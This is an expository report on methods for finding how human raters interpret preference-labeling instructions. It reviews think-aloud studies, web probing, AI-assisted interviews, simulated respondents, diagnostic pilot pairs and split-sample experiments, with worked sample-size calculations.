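For preference data, the risk probably depends on what raters are judging. Checking whether a formula works takes several steps, and a rater can describe each one. Choosing the reply with the better tone may take a second or two and leave nothing to describe. A rater who has to talk about it may fall silent, invent a reason, or slow down and choose more deliberately than usual. In the last case, the transcript could describe the session accurately but misrepresent how the rater normally works. The jam study suggests that raters could be particularly tempted to cite the amount of information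 in a reply, since it is easy to see and defend.

A rating team could compare choices made aloud with choices made silently, but a small study would detect only a large effect. Suppose 30% of silent raters pick the more informative response on a conflicting pair, and thinking aloud reduces this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 290 raters in each group if each judged one such pair.

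### What essay raters say while they score

In essay scoring, as in preference rating, trained people apply written criteria to text, but essay raters usually score one text at a time. Lumley studied the Special Test of English Proficiency, which the Australian government used in immigration decisions. Raters gave each text four scores, for task fulfilment, presentation, organisation and grammar.

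The study's four raters were experienced and had a record of reliability. Lumley chose texts that had received surprising scores in the real test because they were likely to expose difficulties. A second person coded part of the transcripts and agreed with Lumley on 94% of 300 coding decisions.

At first sight, the raters were doing what the test's designers wanted. Of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring, 89% related to features named in the scale, and the scores of any two raters correlated at between 0.71 and 0.91. But the transcripts also showed them applying the same words differently. One task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, and two candidates argued instead that they deserved to win it. The raters disagreed about whether these answers were relevant:

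- Rater 1 found both answers entirely irrelevant and gave each the lowest score awarded to comprehensible writing, although she thought this rather harsh.
- Rater 2 also objected to both. She gave the second answer a higher score than the first, apparently because it was longer.
- Rater 3 did not mention relevance, and worried about whether the meaning was clear.
- Rater 4 accepted the first answer but marked down the second as irrelevant.

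The designers had expected trouble with relevance, so they had discussed it in training and given raters notes that encouraged tolerance. During the session, Rater 2 checked her notes, read that a text was acceptable if it had something to do with the topic, and decided that the text she was judging did not have enough to do with it.

The transcripts also revealed a criterion that was not in the scale. Rater 3 read a short text that seemed to fit the description of a 4 for task fulfilment and said, "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four." She then looked for reasons to take marks off under other headings, explaining that a 4 "should have more in it", and eventually took a mark off for a couple of spelling errors. Her preference for more ideas resembles the unintended reading of "helpful" as "gives the most information". Designers who saw only the lower mark and the spelling errors would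 have had no reason to suspect this preference.

Lumley concludes that raters form an overall impression of a text and then use the scale to justify a score. Counting how often raters mention the official criteria is therefore risky, because they may mention them mainly to defend a decision they have already made. The study used only four raters and 24 difficult texts, so it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary scoring.

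Wolfe's larger study compared raters who agreed with their colleagues to raters who did not. Its 36 raters came in equal numbers from the top, middle and bottom thirds of a pool ranked by agreement, and each judged 24 stories by school students.

| Average per rater | High agreement | Middle | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions voiced before finishing an essay | 0.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Evaluative comments using the guide's wording | 47% | 34% | 34% |
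| Evaluative comments about storytelling | 44% | 41% | 50% |

Asking raters what a criterion means would not reveal the problem in the first row, because raters who decide before they finish reading may understand the criterion perfectly well. On a preference pair, someone listening could notice a rater settling on response A before opening B.

The wording of comments is harder to interpret. Raters who use the guide's vocabulary may have understood the guide as intended, or may only have learned to use its terms. Wolfe did not examine how raters defined terms like "organisation", so two raters with the same codes could have meant different things by them. And because Wolfe ranked raters by agreement, a misreading they all shared would not have lowered anyone's rank.

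Barkaoui (2011) tested whether thinking aloud changes how raters score essays and whether raters report their thoughts fully. Of about 60 raters, 25 scored 12 essays silently and then 12 others while thinking aloud. They did this with two scales, one with a single overall score and one with five separate scores.

Raters who were strict when scoring silently also tended to be strict when thinking aloud, with a correlation of 0.83. But in 10 of 50 comparisons, a rater's severity differed significantly between the two conditions. Chance alone would produce two or three such differences at the 5% level. All the raters scored silently first, and the essays differed between conditions, so practice or the choice of essays may account for some of the change.

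For preference pairs, a general change in severity matters less than a change in what raters notice, because a rater who becomes stricter may mark both responses down and still choose the same one. Barkaoui suggests that reading aloud helps people find small errors but makes it harder to take in the essay as a whole. A team could reduce this risk by telling raters that they only need to say what they are thinking, not read the responses aloud.

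In interviews afterwards, 19 of the 25 raters said talking had not affected their scores, though 7 felt it may have changed how they went about the task. Nine said they had been unable to voice all their thoughts, and six of those were experienced raters. That fits Ericsson and Simon's point that practised tasks leave less to report, but the numbers are small. Seven raters showed signs of speaking for an audience, despite instructions to talk as if to themselves. Raters who know their employer will hear the recording have a stronger reason to use the official vocabulary.

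### Automating transcription and coding

Think-aloud studies have usually been small because coding the transcripts takes so long. Wurgaft and colleagues automated the coding in an online study of 640 people, who each attempted ten number puzzles. Software reminded participants to keep talking if they had been too quiet over a 20-second period. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the steps the person had tried.

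To test the coding, two of the researchers mapped 50 transcripts by hand, and the team compared these maps with ones made by seven language models. Every model agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best three came fairly close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did best, and newer models may do better.

Claude coded all 4,947 usable transcripts in under two hours for $74. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50, and at that pace the full set would have taken 816 hours. One person working at the same pace would need about 33 hours to code recordings of 20 raters judging ten pairs each, although noting which features raters mention should be quicker than mapping every step of a calculation.

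Despite the practice problems and automatic reminders, 1,240 of the 6,400 remotely recorded attempts (19%) contained nothing relevant to the task. If raters who say little also tend to choose quickly and by intuition, dropping their recordings would exclude the people whose judgments are hardest to study.

Number puzzles are unusually easy to code because every step is a definite calculation, and the researchers' software could automatically catch a map with a wrong result or a number that wasn't available. There is no such check for a remark like "this one covers more". It could refer to the amount of information, the length of the response or how completely it solves the problem, and a coder who guesses wrong would hide the difference the team wants to find. Before using a model to code hundreds of sessions, a team should have two people code a sample of its own raters' transcripts and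 check whether the model distinguishes these meanings as well as they do.

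## Written probes and interviews conducted by AI

Interviews and think-aloud sessions usually cover a few dozen people, because someone has to run each session and study the recording. A team can reach hundreds of raters by putting written questions on the rating screen. Survey researchers call this web probing. Behr, Meitinger and colleagues (2017) define it in *Web probing* as following a closed question in a web survey with open-ended questions modelled on those in cognitive interviews. The studies that tested it used survey questions, not preference pairs.

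### Putting the questions on the rating screen

Four kinds of question suit a rating task. The examples in the table refer to the spreadsheet pair, in which only response A fixes the formula.

| What the rater does | Example |
|---|---|
| Explains a choice | "Why did you choose response B?" |
| Restates the criterion | "In your own words, what does 'more helpful' ask you to look for?" |
| Says which cases the word covers | "What kinds of response did you have in mind when you read 'helpful'?" |
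| Judges a described case | "One response fixes the user's problem in a line. The other gives a page of background but no fix. Which should you choose under the instructions?" |

Describing a case removes some of the other reasons a rater might pick B. Chloe, who has never used a spreadsheet, can read in the description whether the repair succeeds. Ben, who skips long responses, has only a few short sentences to read. Ana would still choose the page of background, since she takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Dev knows the intended meaning but thinks an assistant should teach. He would probably choose the fix if asked which response is better under the instructions, and the background if asked for his personal view, so asking both questions would distinguish him from Ana.

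Like answer keys, described cases can detect only interpretations the designers already suspect. They may also alert raters to a distinction they ignore when rating, so the cases should come after the open questions.

The layout and order of probes affect how well people answer them. Behr and Neuert (2023), in *Cognitive Interviewing and its online implementation "Web Probing"*, advise putting each probe on its own screen and repeating the original question and answer there. Early evidence suggests that when people are asked to explain their choice before they are asked what a term means, more of them respond and fewer answer a different question from the one on the screen. People who see several probes with the same layout may stop reading them.

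Paid panel members who knew they were testing a questionnaire managed 21 probes in 20 to 25 minutes, though slightly more of them dropped out than with fewer probes. In studies that did not tell participants about the test, six to eight probes in 15 minutes worked well. Raters judge far more pairs than these studies had probes, and the jam experiment suggests that having to justify every choice could change their preferences.

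A team could instead adapt a method that Howard Schuman proposed in 1966, in which different groups of respondents get follow-up questions on different items. Each rater would explain their choices on a few randomly chosen pairs and judge the rest as usual. The team could also wait until the end of a session to ask its questions. Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, notes that late probes don't interrupt the natural flow of a survey. Late probes would also avoid drawing raters' attention to the word "helpful" while they still have pairs to judge.

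### Turning the answers into an estimate

Suppose a team sends its probes to 200 raters drawn at random from a large workforce. Two people independently sort the answers into "solves the user's problem", "gives the most information", other readings and unusable answers. They should not see which response each rater picked, because if they knew that someone had picked B, they might take an ambiguous remark like "it's more complete" to be about information.

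Suppose 28 answers are blank or unintelligible, and 52 of the other 172 describe "gives the most information". The estimated share is p = 52/172, or 30.2%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.302 ± 1.96 × √(0.302 × 0.698/172) = 0.302 ± 0.069

The share is therefore between about 23% and 37%. The two readings conflict on 15% of pairs, so if every rater judges the same number of pairs, between 3.5% and 5.6% of all choices would go against the designers' meaning.

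The interval reflects only random sampling error. The share in the sample would be 26% if none of the 28 raters with unusable answers held the unintended reading, and 40% if all of them did. Raters who skip probes may well skip instructions too, so the team shouldn't assume they resemble the others.

Coding errors matter most for rare readings. Suppose coders recognise 90% of the misreaders and wrongly count 5% of everyone else as misreaders. If 30% of raters were misreaders, the coders would report 30.5%, but if only 5% were, they would report about 9%.

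Asking more raters makes a rare interpretation of an instruction much easier to find. If 5% of raters hold it and half of those reveal it when asked, 172 usable answers have a 99% chance of exposing it, compared with 22% for ten interviews.

### Web probing compared with interviews

Meitinger and Behr (2016), in *Comparing Cognitive Interviewing and Online Probing*, tested ten questions about national pride on 20 interviewees and 532 web respondents in Germany. For each question, 105 to 110 of the web respondents received probes. Almost all the interviewees gave usable answers, which averaged 47 words. On the web, 10.5% to 31.4% of the answers were missing or unusable, depending on the probe, and the rest averaged 12 words.

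The interviews revealed 17 types of problem and the web probes 12, with a large overlap. Of the problems found in interviews, 22% came from remarks that people volunteered before the interviewer asked a probe, and the web survey had no place for such remarks. But the interviewers encouraged people to point out flaws, while the web survey did not, so some of the extra problems may be false alarms.

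The web survey gave a better idea of what people across the country had in mind. When asked about the "fair and equal treatment of all groups in society", 70% of interviewees thought of ethnic minorities, compared with 28% of web respondents. Meitinger and Behr suggest this was because the interviewees all came from the area around Mannheim, a city with many residents from migrant families. Some web respondents thought of age discrimination (12%) or discrimination against women (10%), which no interviewee mentioned. A team that interviewed raters from only one vendor could be misled in the same way.

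*Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing* (Lenzner and Neuert, 2017) repeated the comparison with four questions, 20 interviewees and 508 web respondents. The table shows some of the problems it found.

| Problem | Interviews | Web |
|---|---|---|
| "Civil disobedience" is unfamiliar | 30% | 5% |
| "Civil disobedience" suggests violence | 15% | 12% |
| "National elections" brings all sorts of elections to mind | 55% | 53% |
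| "Citizen of the world" means anyone living in the world | 15% | 13% |

Interviews and written web probes differed widely in how many people found a term unfamiliar, but gave similar figures for definite misreadings like Ana's. Lenzner and Neuert think interviewees often admitted to being unsure before explaining what the term probably meant, whereas web respondents went straight to the explanation. The close match on misreadings could partly be luck, because only three of the 20 interviewees (15%) misread the term, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

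Both methods led to the same revisions of all four questions. However, the same two researchers analysed both sets of answers, so one set could have influenced how they interpreted the other. On average, 14% of the web answers were unusable, the same proportion as in the invented example.

Web probing also makes it practical to compare how people in different countries interpret a question. Behr and Neuert describe a study that asked people how proud they were of their country's social security system. In Mexico, 39% of web respondents thought of public safety, because the Spanish word "seguridad" covers both ideas. A team that translates its instructions could use probes to discover similar differences in interpretation.

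Web probing is cheaper per person than interviewing. In Meitinger and Behr's study it cost €3.76, compared with €107 for an interview, although the web figure excludes programming and analysis. Behr and Neuert recommend web probing as a supplement to interviews, not a replacement. Designers can first use interviews to find the different ways raters read an instruction, then use written probes to estimate how common each reading is.

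### Reasons that raters write beside their choices

Some teams already collect explanations as part of the rating task. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia had three to five annotators judge each pair of responses and write a reason for their preference. The annotators chose from six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or marked both responses invalid. Before the data were cleaned, agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

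When raters disagree, their reasons can show whether they read the instruction differently or disagree about a fact. Suppose two raters choose A because it fixes the formula. If a third chooses B because "it covers more errors", the raters may have read the instruction differently. But if the third writes "A's formula still doesn't work", they disagree about whether A fixes the formula.

Wang and colleagues' cleaning rules tend to remove such pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments, then dropped pairs if these judgments were far apart or their average rounded to zero. This raised kappa to 0.878. In the invented example, three raters would split on 63% of the conflicting pairs, and the rules would discard all of these if the raters expressed equally strong preferences. Only 7% of the remaining conflicting pairs would carry the wrong label, compared with 30% with one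 rater per pair. But the reward model's training data would lose most of the pairs that distinguish solving a problem from supplying information, and the team would lose the explanations most likely to reveal the misreading. The team should therefore read those explanations before cleaning the data.

The annotators' stated reasons may not reflect what drove their choices. Nvidia's annotators had just scored both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so they had those words in mind when they explained their preferences. Wang and colleagues also found that training on the reasons did not help. A model trained to write a human-style justification before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while a model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The lower score does not show that the reasons were false,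 since imitating an explanation is a different task from predicting a choice.

Raters may also choose first and then look for a justification, as Lumley's essay raters seemed to do. This is a serious problem for a team that wants to explain a particular choice, but less so for one looking for misreadings. A rater who defends choosing response B by writing "it gives more information" evidently thinks the instructions make that a good reason, even if they chose B for its friendly tone. But an answer such as "it solves the problem better" may only repeat the guidelines, so counting such answers would probably overstate how many raters apply the intended reading.

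### AI systems that interview people

Unlike a fixed written probe, a chatbot can follow up on a vague answer. If Ana writes that B is "more complete", the chatbot can ask "Complete in what way?"

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested chatbots in a web survey of 1,800 people. The chatbots asked for more detail, steered people back to the question, or proposed a category for an answer and asked the person to confirm it. They drew out more detailed and informative answers but made people's experience of the survey slightly worse. They also coded answers moderately well during the conversation, but were slightly too likely to assign categories that didn't apply, because people tended to agree with what the chatbot proposed.

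That tendency would be a particular problem for a rating team. Ana might well say yes if the chatbot asked her, "So by 'helpful' you mean that it solves the user's problem?" The chatbot should ask only open questions, and the team can code the answers afterwards.

An interviewer can draw out detailed answers without finding a misunderstanding. *From Prompts to Probes*, an experiment with 151 people, compared ways of generating follow-up questions by counting the words and themes in the answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, found no reports of interviewers inventing questions or asking them out of order, but concluded that the quality of their follow-up questions was unclear. These measures cannot show whether an AI interviewer notices a misread word as often as a skilled person does. To find out, a team could have people and a chatbot interview similar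 groups of raters, then compare the interpretations each uncovers.

NORC's *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* recommends piloting the chatbot's instructions separately for each question. It also advises against heavy probing early in a survey, which may make more people drop out.

### AI systems that stand in for people

Researchers have also asked language models to play the respondents, to test draft questions without human participants. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) used 20 deliberately flawed questions and seven established ones for comparison. The best version of simulated cognitive testing found 75% of the flaws with few false alarms. Testing a 20-question survey took under an hour and cost a few dollars, but the results depended heavily on the prompt and the model.

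A rating team could similarly ask a model to list everything that "more helpful" might mean. Even a mediocre list could be useful, because the designers can judge for themselves whether the instruction permits each reading. To find out how many people hold each reading, they would still need real raters.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested whether simulations can predict people's answers. They used an earlier survey to simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answer 22 new questions as each resident. They registered the predictions before 1,161 real residents answered, so the model could not have memorised the results.

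The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But on 20 of the 22 questions, the spread of answers differed significantly from that of real residents. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. The simulation also overstated residents' knowledge. Only 4% of simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real ones.

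Both faults could hide a misreading held by a minority of raters. Simulated raters might all settle on the same meaning of "helpful", or apply a definition that real raters never read. Newer models may do better, but Bafna and colleagues did not test whether simulations can find comprehension problems. They recommend using simulations to decide which questions to test in interviews and a pilot.

### Raters who answer with a chatbot

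Asking raters for written answers gives them a reason to use a chatbot. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026) that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using one. The article relies on internal documents and anonymous contractors and does not establish how common the practice is.

According to the documents, reviewers must not use AI detectors to check contractors' work, because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

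If a rater lets a chatbot choose between the responses, the preference data will contain the chatbot's reading of the instruction. If the rater uses it only to write the explanation, their own misreading will still affect the data, but the team may not find out, because a chatbot that has seen the guidelines can easily state the intended meaning. In the invented example, if one rater in five pasted in such a statement, whatever their own reading, the measured share of misreaders would fall from 30% to 24%, or to 6% if four in five did so.

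Rates of AI use vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They could not confirm these suspicions, and contracted raters may behave differently from survey participants. Xu and Malkin also cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise texts, a task closer to annotation.

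Copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use, and Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes to detect it. Pasting alone isn't proof, since a rater might be quoting the response under discussion. Blocking pasting can also lower data quality, as it did on Mechanical Turk. A rating team could reduce the temptation to use AI by asking for rough notes, accepting answers in the rater's first language and promising that writing style will not affect pay.

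Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Such a rater could define "helpful" exactly as the designers do, and the written answer would not reveal the sabotage.

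## Pilot tests built to separate one reading from another

Raters' written explanations can mislead a team if a chatbot wrote them or the rater just repeated the guidelines. A pilot test, in which a small group does the real task before full data collection, also lets the team examine the raters' choices. An ordinary pilot would probably miss a misreading like Ana's, but a team can improve it by adding diagnostic pairs, on which the suspected readings favour different responses.

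### What an ordinary pilot misses

Survey researchers use pilots to find practical faults. The guide *Surveys in clinical research* lists ambiguous phrasing, technical glitches and cultural mismatches among them. It recommends timing respondents, setting limits for skipped questions, and including a space for suggested improvements. A rating team would usually also measure agreement between raters.

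Ana, who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", could pass all of these checks. She works at a normal pace, skips nothing and has no suggestions, because the instruction seems clear to her. If 30% of raters read it her way and nobody made mistakes, two raters would still agree on 93.7% of pairs. The pilot would be more likely to catch Ben, who clicks without reading and finishes too fast, or Chloe, who knows nothing about spreadsheets and might skip pairs if the screen allowed it. Raters who misread the instruction as Ana does may even look efficient, because informativeness is arguably easier to judge than helpfulness.

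### Designing pairs that separate the readings

For the invented example, a team could build its pilot in five steps:

1. List the plausible readings of "more helpful". Interviews, written probes and a language model can all suggest candidates. Suppose the list is "solves the user's problem" (the intended reading), "gives the most information" and "is the longest".
2. Write several pairs on which the intended reading favours one response and another reading favours the other. The two responses should otherwise be alike in tone, grammar and layout.
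3. Ask two or three designers to answer the pairs separately, without seeing the expected answers, and drop any pair on which they disagree. Someone should also answer as a misreader would, to confirm that the pair really separates the readings.
4. Mix the diagnostic pairs among ordinary ones, for example five in a set of 40, and shuffle which response appears first. Raters who notice a run of odd pairs may guess that they are taking a test.
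5. Compare each rater's choices with the intended answers.

Long responses usually contain more information, so a team needs more than one kind of response pair to distinguish those two readings. Throughout the table, only response A solves the problem.

| Response A | Response B | Most information | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix | Long, detailed background | B | B |
| Long, repetitive walk-through of the fix | Shorter overview packed with facts | B | A |
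| Short fix with several facts | Long reply that mostly restates the question | A | B |

A rater who reads the instructions as intended picks A in every row. A rater who favors information picks B, B, A, and one who favors length picks B, A, B. The team would need several pairs of each kind to classify raters reliably.

Pairs written for a pilot test can make the conflict between the two readings too obvious. A rater might choose the response that fixes the problem when the alternative is a page of irrelevant background, but choose the more informative response when both at least partly fix the problem. Designers can avoid this by using real pairs. The two readings conflict on 15% of those, so designers would need to look through about 33 to find five that work for the test.

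Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used pairs of this kind to train people to follow one of two rules when comparing routes in a simple driving game. They chose some practice pairs on which the rules favoured different routes, so anyone who applied the wrong rule would find out from the feedback.

### How many pairs each rater needs

Suppose each rater judges five diagnostic pairs that set the fix against the most information, and the team assigns raters the reading that fits at least three of their choices. If raters depart from their own reading by accident on 10% of pairs, the team misclassifies a rater only when three or more of the five choices are slips:

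10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

That is less than 1%, whereas most misreaders would pass a test of ten random ordinary pairs.

The result depends heavily on the slip rate. At 20%, which would match the three-day repeat experiment with AI responses, the team would misclassify 5.8% of raters and would need 13 pairs to get below 1%. These errors matter most when the misreading is rare. If five of 100 raters are misreaders, the team would correctly flag about five raters and wrongly flag five or six of the other 95.

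The majority rule also works only if every rater has a steady reading. Chloe guesses, so she has an even chance of being classed as a misreader. She would split her choices 3–2 one way or the other 62.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a rater with a steady reading and a 10% slip rate. The team could set aside raters with a 3–2 split and ask them what they were looking for.

Raters who consistently pick the more informative response need a follow-up question too, because someone like Dev, who disagrees with the designers' standard, may make the same choices as Ana. The pairs show which standard a rater applied, but not whether the rater would switch to the intended one after hearing it.

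### How many raters the pilot needs

If diagnostic pairs almost always expose the readings they test, a team can set the detection rate close to 1 in Blair and Conrad's formula for interviews. Perneger, Courvoisier and colleagues (2014) worked through it for a range of cases in *Sample size for pre-tests of questionnaires*. A problem that affects 5% of people has a 40% chance of appearing among 10 participants and a 79% chance among 30. Reaching 90% takes 45 participants. *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015) gives 59 for 95%.

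Interviewers who notice a misreading half the time would need 119 interviews to detect it as reliably as 59 pilot raters. The comparison holds only for readings that the pairs test.

A single apparent misreader is weak evidence, because even a careful rater can slip on three of five pairs. If each rater has a 10% chance of slipping on each pair, there is a 23% chance that at least one of 30 raters who read the instruction as intended will look like a misreader. A team could wait for a second case before changing the instruction. Perneger and colleagues calculate that a team needs 59 people for an 80% chance of seeing at least two cases of a problem that affects 5% of people.

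Even if none of 30 raters shows the misreading, up to 10% of the workforce could still have it, at the 95% confidence level. In the invented example, at most 1.5% of choices would then conflict with the designers' meaning, which some teams might accept. Perneger and colleagues recommend 30 as a default and suggest recruiting people who are more likely to have difficulty, such as members of cultural minorities. Recruiting this way makes a problem easier to find but inflates the pilot's estimate of how common it is.

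### Readings that nobody thought of

The main weakness of diagnostic pairs is that they test only the readings on the team's list, which can easily be incomplete. In *In Search of Ambiguity*, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) asked crowdworkers to find images for which the question "Is there a dog in this image?" had no clear answer. One worker submitted a Chihuahua with the label "toy dog". The researchers had thought only of children's toys and didn't know that the phrase also refers to small breeds. Another worker submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

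Suppose some raters take "more helpful" to mean "friendlier", and nobody on the team has considered this reading. The team has matched the tone of the two responses in every diagnostic pair, so these raters have no basis for choosing and will seem to be guessing.

Designers can guard against this by also answering a random sample of ordinary pairs. If an unforeseen reading leads to a different answer from theirs on 15% of pairs, a sample of 40 will contain about six such pairs, and the chance that it contains none is well under 1%. If nearly all raters share that reading, most will disagree with the designers on those pairs, and the team can ask why. A reading held by only a few raters would be much harder to spot this way, because their choices would look like random mistakes.

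### Comparing two versions of an instruction

In a split-sample experiment, a team randomly assigns raters to different versions of a task. Half might see "choose the more helpful response" and the other half "choose the response that does more to solve the user's problem". Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their choices differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the likely cause.

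Diagnostic pairs make such an experiment far more efficient. If the new wording cuts the share of misreaders from 30% to 10%, the team needs about 62 raters in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If each rater judges five diagnostic pairs, the team collects about 310 choices per half.

If the team instead compared raters with the designers on ordinary pairs, then with a 10% slip rate, the share of choices that differ from the designers' would fall only from 13.6% to 11.2%. Detecting that drop would take about 3,000 choices per half if choices were independent, and more in practice because choices by the same rater are not.

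If the two halves make the same choices, both wordings may have produced the same misreading. If their choices differ, the team knows that wording matters but still needs the designers' answers to tell which version works better.

### Five layouts for one labeling task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a split-sample experiment on hate-speech labels. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of the five layouts. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples, then judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each layout was used to collect three judgments per tweet on the same 3,000 tweets.

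The researchers then trained copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version. They tested every copy on tweets it had not been trained on, using labels from all five versions. Each accuracy figure in the table is the average of the model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
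|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: separate screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: separate screens, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

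The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. To explain the low counts, they suggest that people may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the categories together made the difference between them seem more important. In D and E, which showed each tweet twice, people may have grown tired in the second half.

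Differences in how raters understood the instructions could also have contributed. The tutorial defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but then said that some tweets contain both. Someone who took the definition literally would never tick both boxes, and seeing the boxes side by side could encourage that reading. The experiment did not test this explanation, but including tweets that plainly contained both a hateful attack and unrelated swearing might have tested it.

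No layout produced the best model for both kinds of label. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, though they might have if each layout had taught its model a distinct meaning. The majority labels from different layouts often disagreed, especially for hate speech, but some of that disagreement was noise because each majority label came from only three judgments. Kern and colleagues could not measure how much was noise because they did not have two separate groups use the same layout.

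They recommend varying the layout within a project until researchers know more about which designs work best. This would spread the influence of layout without removing it. A team that wants raters to apply a single standard would do better to choose the version whose raters most often give the designers' answers.

### Changing the rule that raters follow

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had an advantage that most teams lack, because they could calculate which choice each rule required. Their raters watched pairs of short routes in a game in which a van loses points for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone the scoring, then compared their choices with two rules:

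- Points so far: prefer the route that has earned more points by the end of the clip. The paper calls this total the partial return.
- Best decisions: prefer the route that stays closer to the best possible play. The paper calls the shortfall regret.

The rules can conflict. If one route collects a coin but leads away from the destination, and the other collects nothing but gets closer, the first has more points so far but the second reflects better decisions. As in the invented example, two raters can understand the same facts and apply different standards to them.

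In one experiment, the researchers trained ten people in each rule and gave ten others no training. The trained groups learned to calculate the relevant quantity, saw a worked example and practised with feedback. Each person then judged 50 new pairs. A second experiment used the same training but tested people on a game with a spaceship and different scoring. In a third, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

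| Change | Rule | Choices that matched it, control group | Choices that matched it, changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Best decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Best decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question only | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question only | Best decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

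By default, people leaned towards the best-decisions rule. Changing a few words moved them about ten percentage points towards the other rule. Training moved them about 22 points in the same game, but the training groups also got a question that named their rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so training alone does not account for the whole gain.

The best-decisions rule did not carry over to the new game. People who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Raters might have the same problem with long guidelines that ask them to weigh several qualities at once.

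People could also follow a rule they did not fully accept. Those trained to count points in the original game rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the best-decisions rule. This is encouraging for a team with raters like Dev, who know the designers' standard but would prefer another.

Designers' intuitions about wording were less dependable. The researchers voted on which of their proposed questions would work best, but the winning question for the best-decisions rule had no measurable effect. In a further experiment, they added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each route would leave the van, aiming to shift choices towards a third rule based on expected outcomes. The question significantly shifted choices towards the best-decisions rule instead. A team that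 revises an instruction could likewise replace one unintended reading with another.

The groups were small, and the significance tests count choices instead of people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers removed many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, 19 of 49 in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the first training experiment, they removed 1 of 11 people from the best-decisions group but 9 of 19 from each of the other groups, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

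Following a rule more closely did not always improve the final model. People trained to count points made choices that fitted the rule better, but those choices produced a poor reward function because they left important parts of the scoring undetermined. The study did not use AI responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that their rules largely coincide when people judge single replies.

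### Finding ambiguous cases to add to the guidelines

Once a pilot has exposed a misreading, the designers have to explain the criterion better. Pradhan and colleagues tested a way to do this with the workers' help. Workers first look for cases the instructions leave unclear and give each a short name, such as "toy dog". The designers decide how to treat some of these cases and add them to the instructions. A new group of workers then does the labeling.

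The researchers tried this on three questions about images of dogs, each with two possible intended meanings. Nine workers judged each image. In one task, wolves and foxes were supposed to count as dogs because the imagined client wanted a model that would avoid animals. Workers gave the intended answer 70.1% of the time without examples and 66.4% with randomly chosen ones. The rate was 89.5% when the examples were ambiguous images and 91.0% when workers saw only the short labels for those cases.

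Random examples helped so little because most of the difficulty lay in the ambiguous images. With random examples, workers in this task were 98.6% accurate on clear images but only 41.7% accurate on ambiguous ones, where even a majority vote among nine people gave the wrong answer. Learning how to treat one ambiguous case also helped workers with related cases. After they learned that robot dogs did not count, their accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to between 89% and 100%, although none of their examples showed a stuffed toy.

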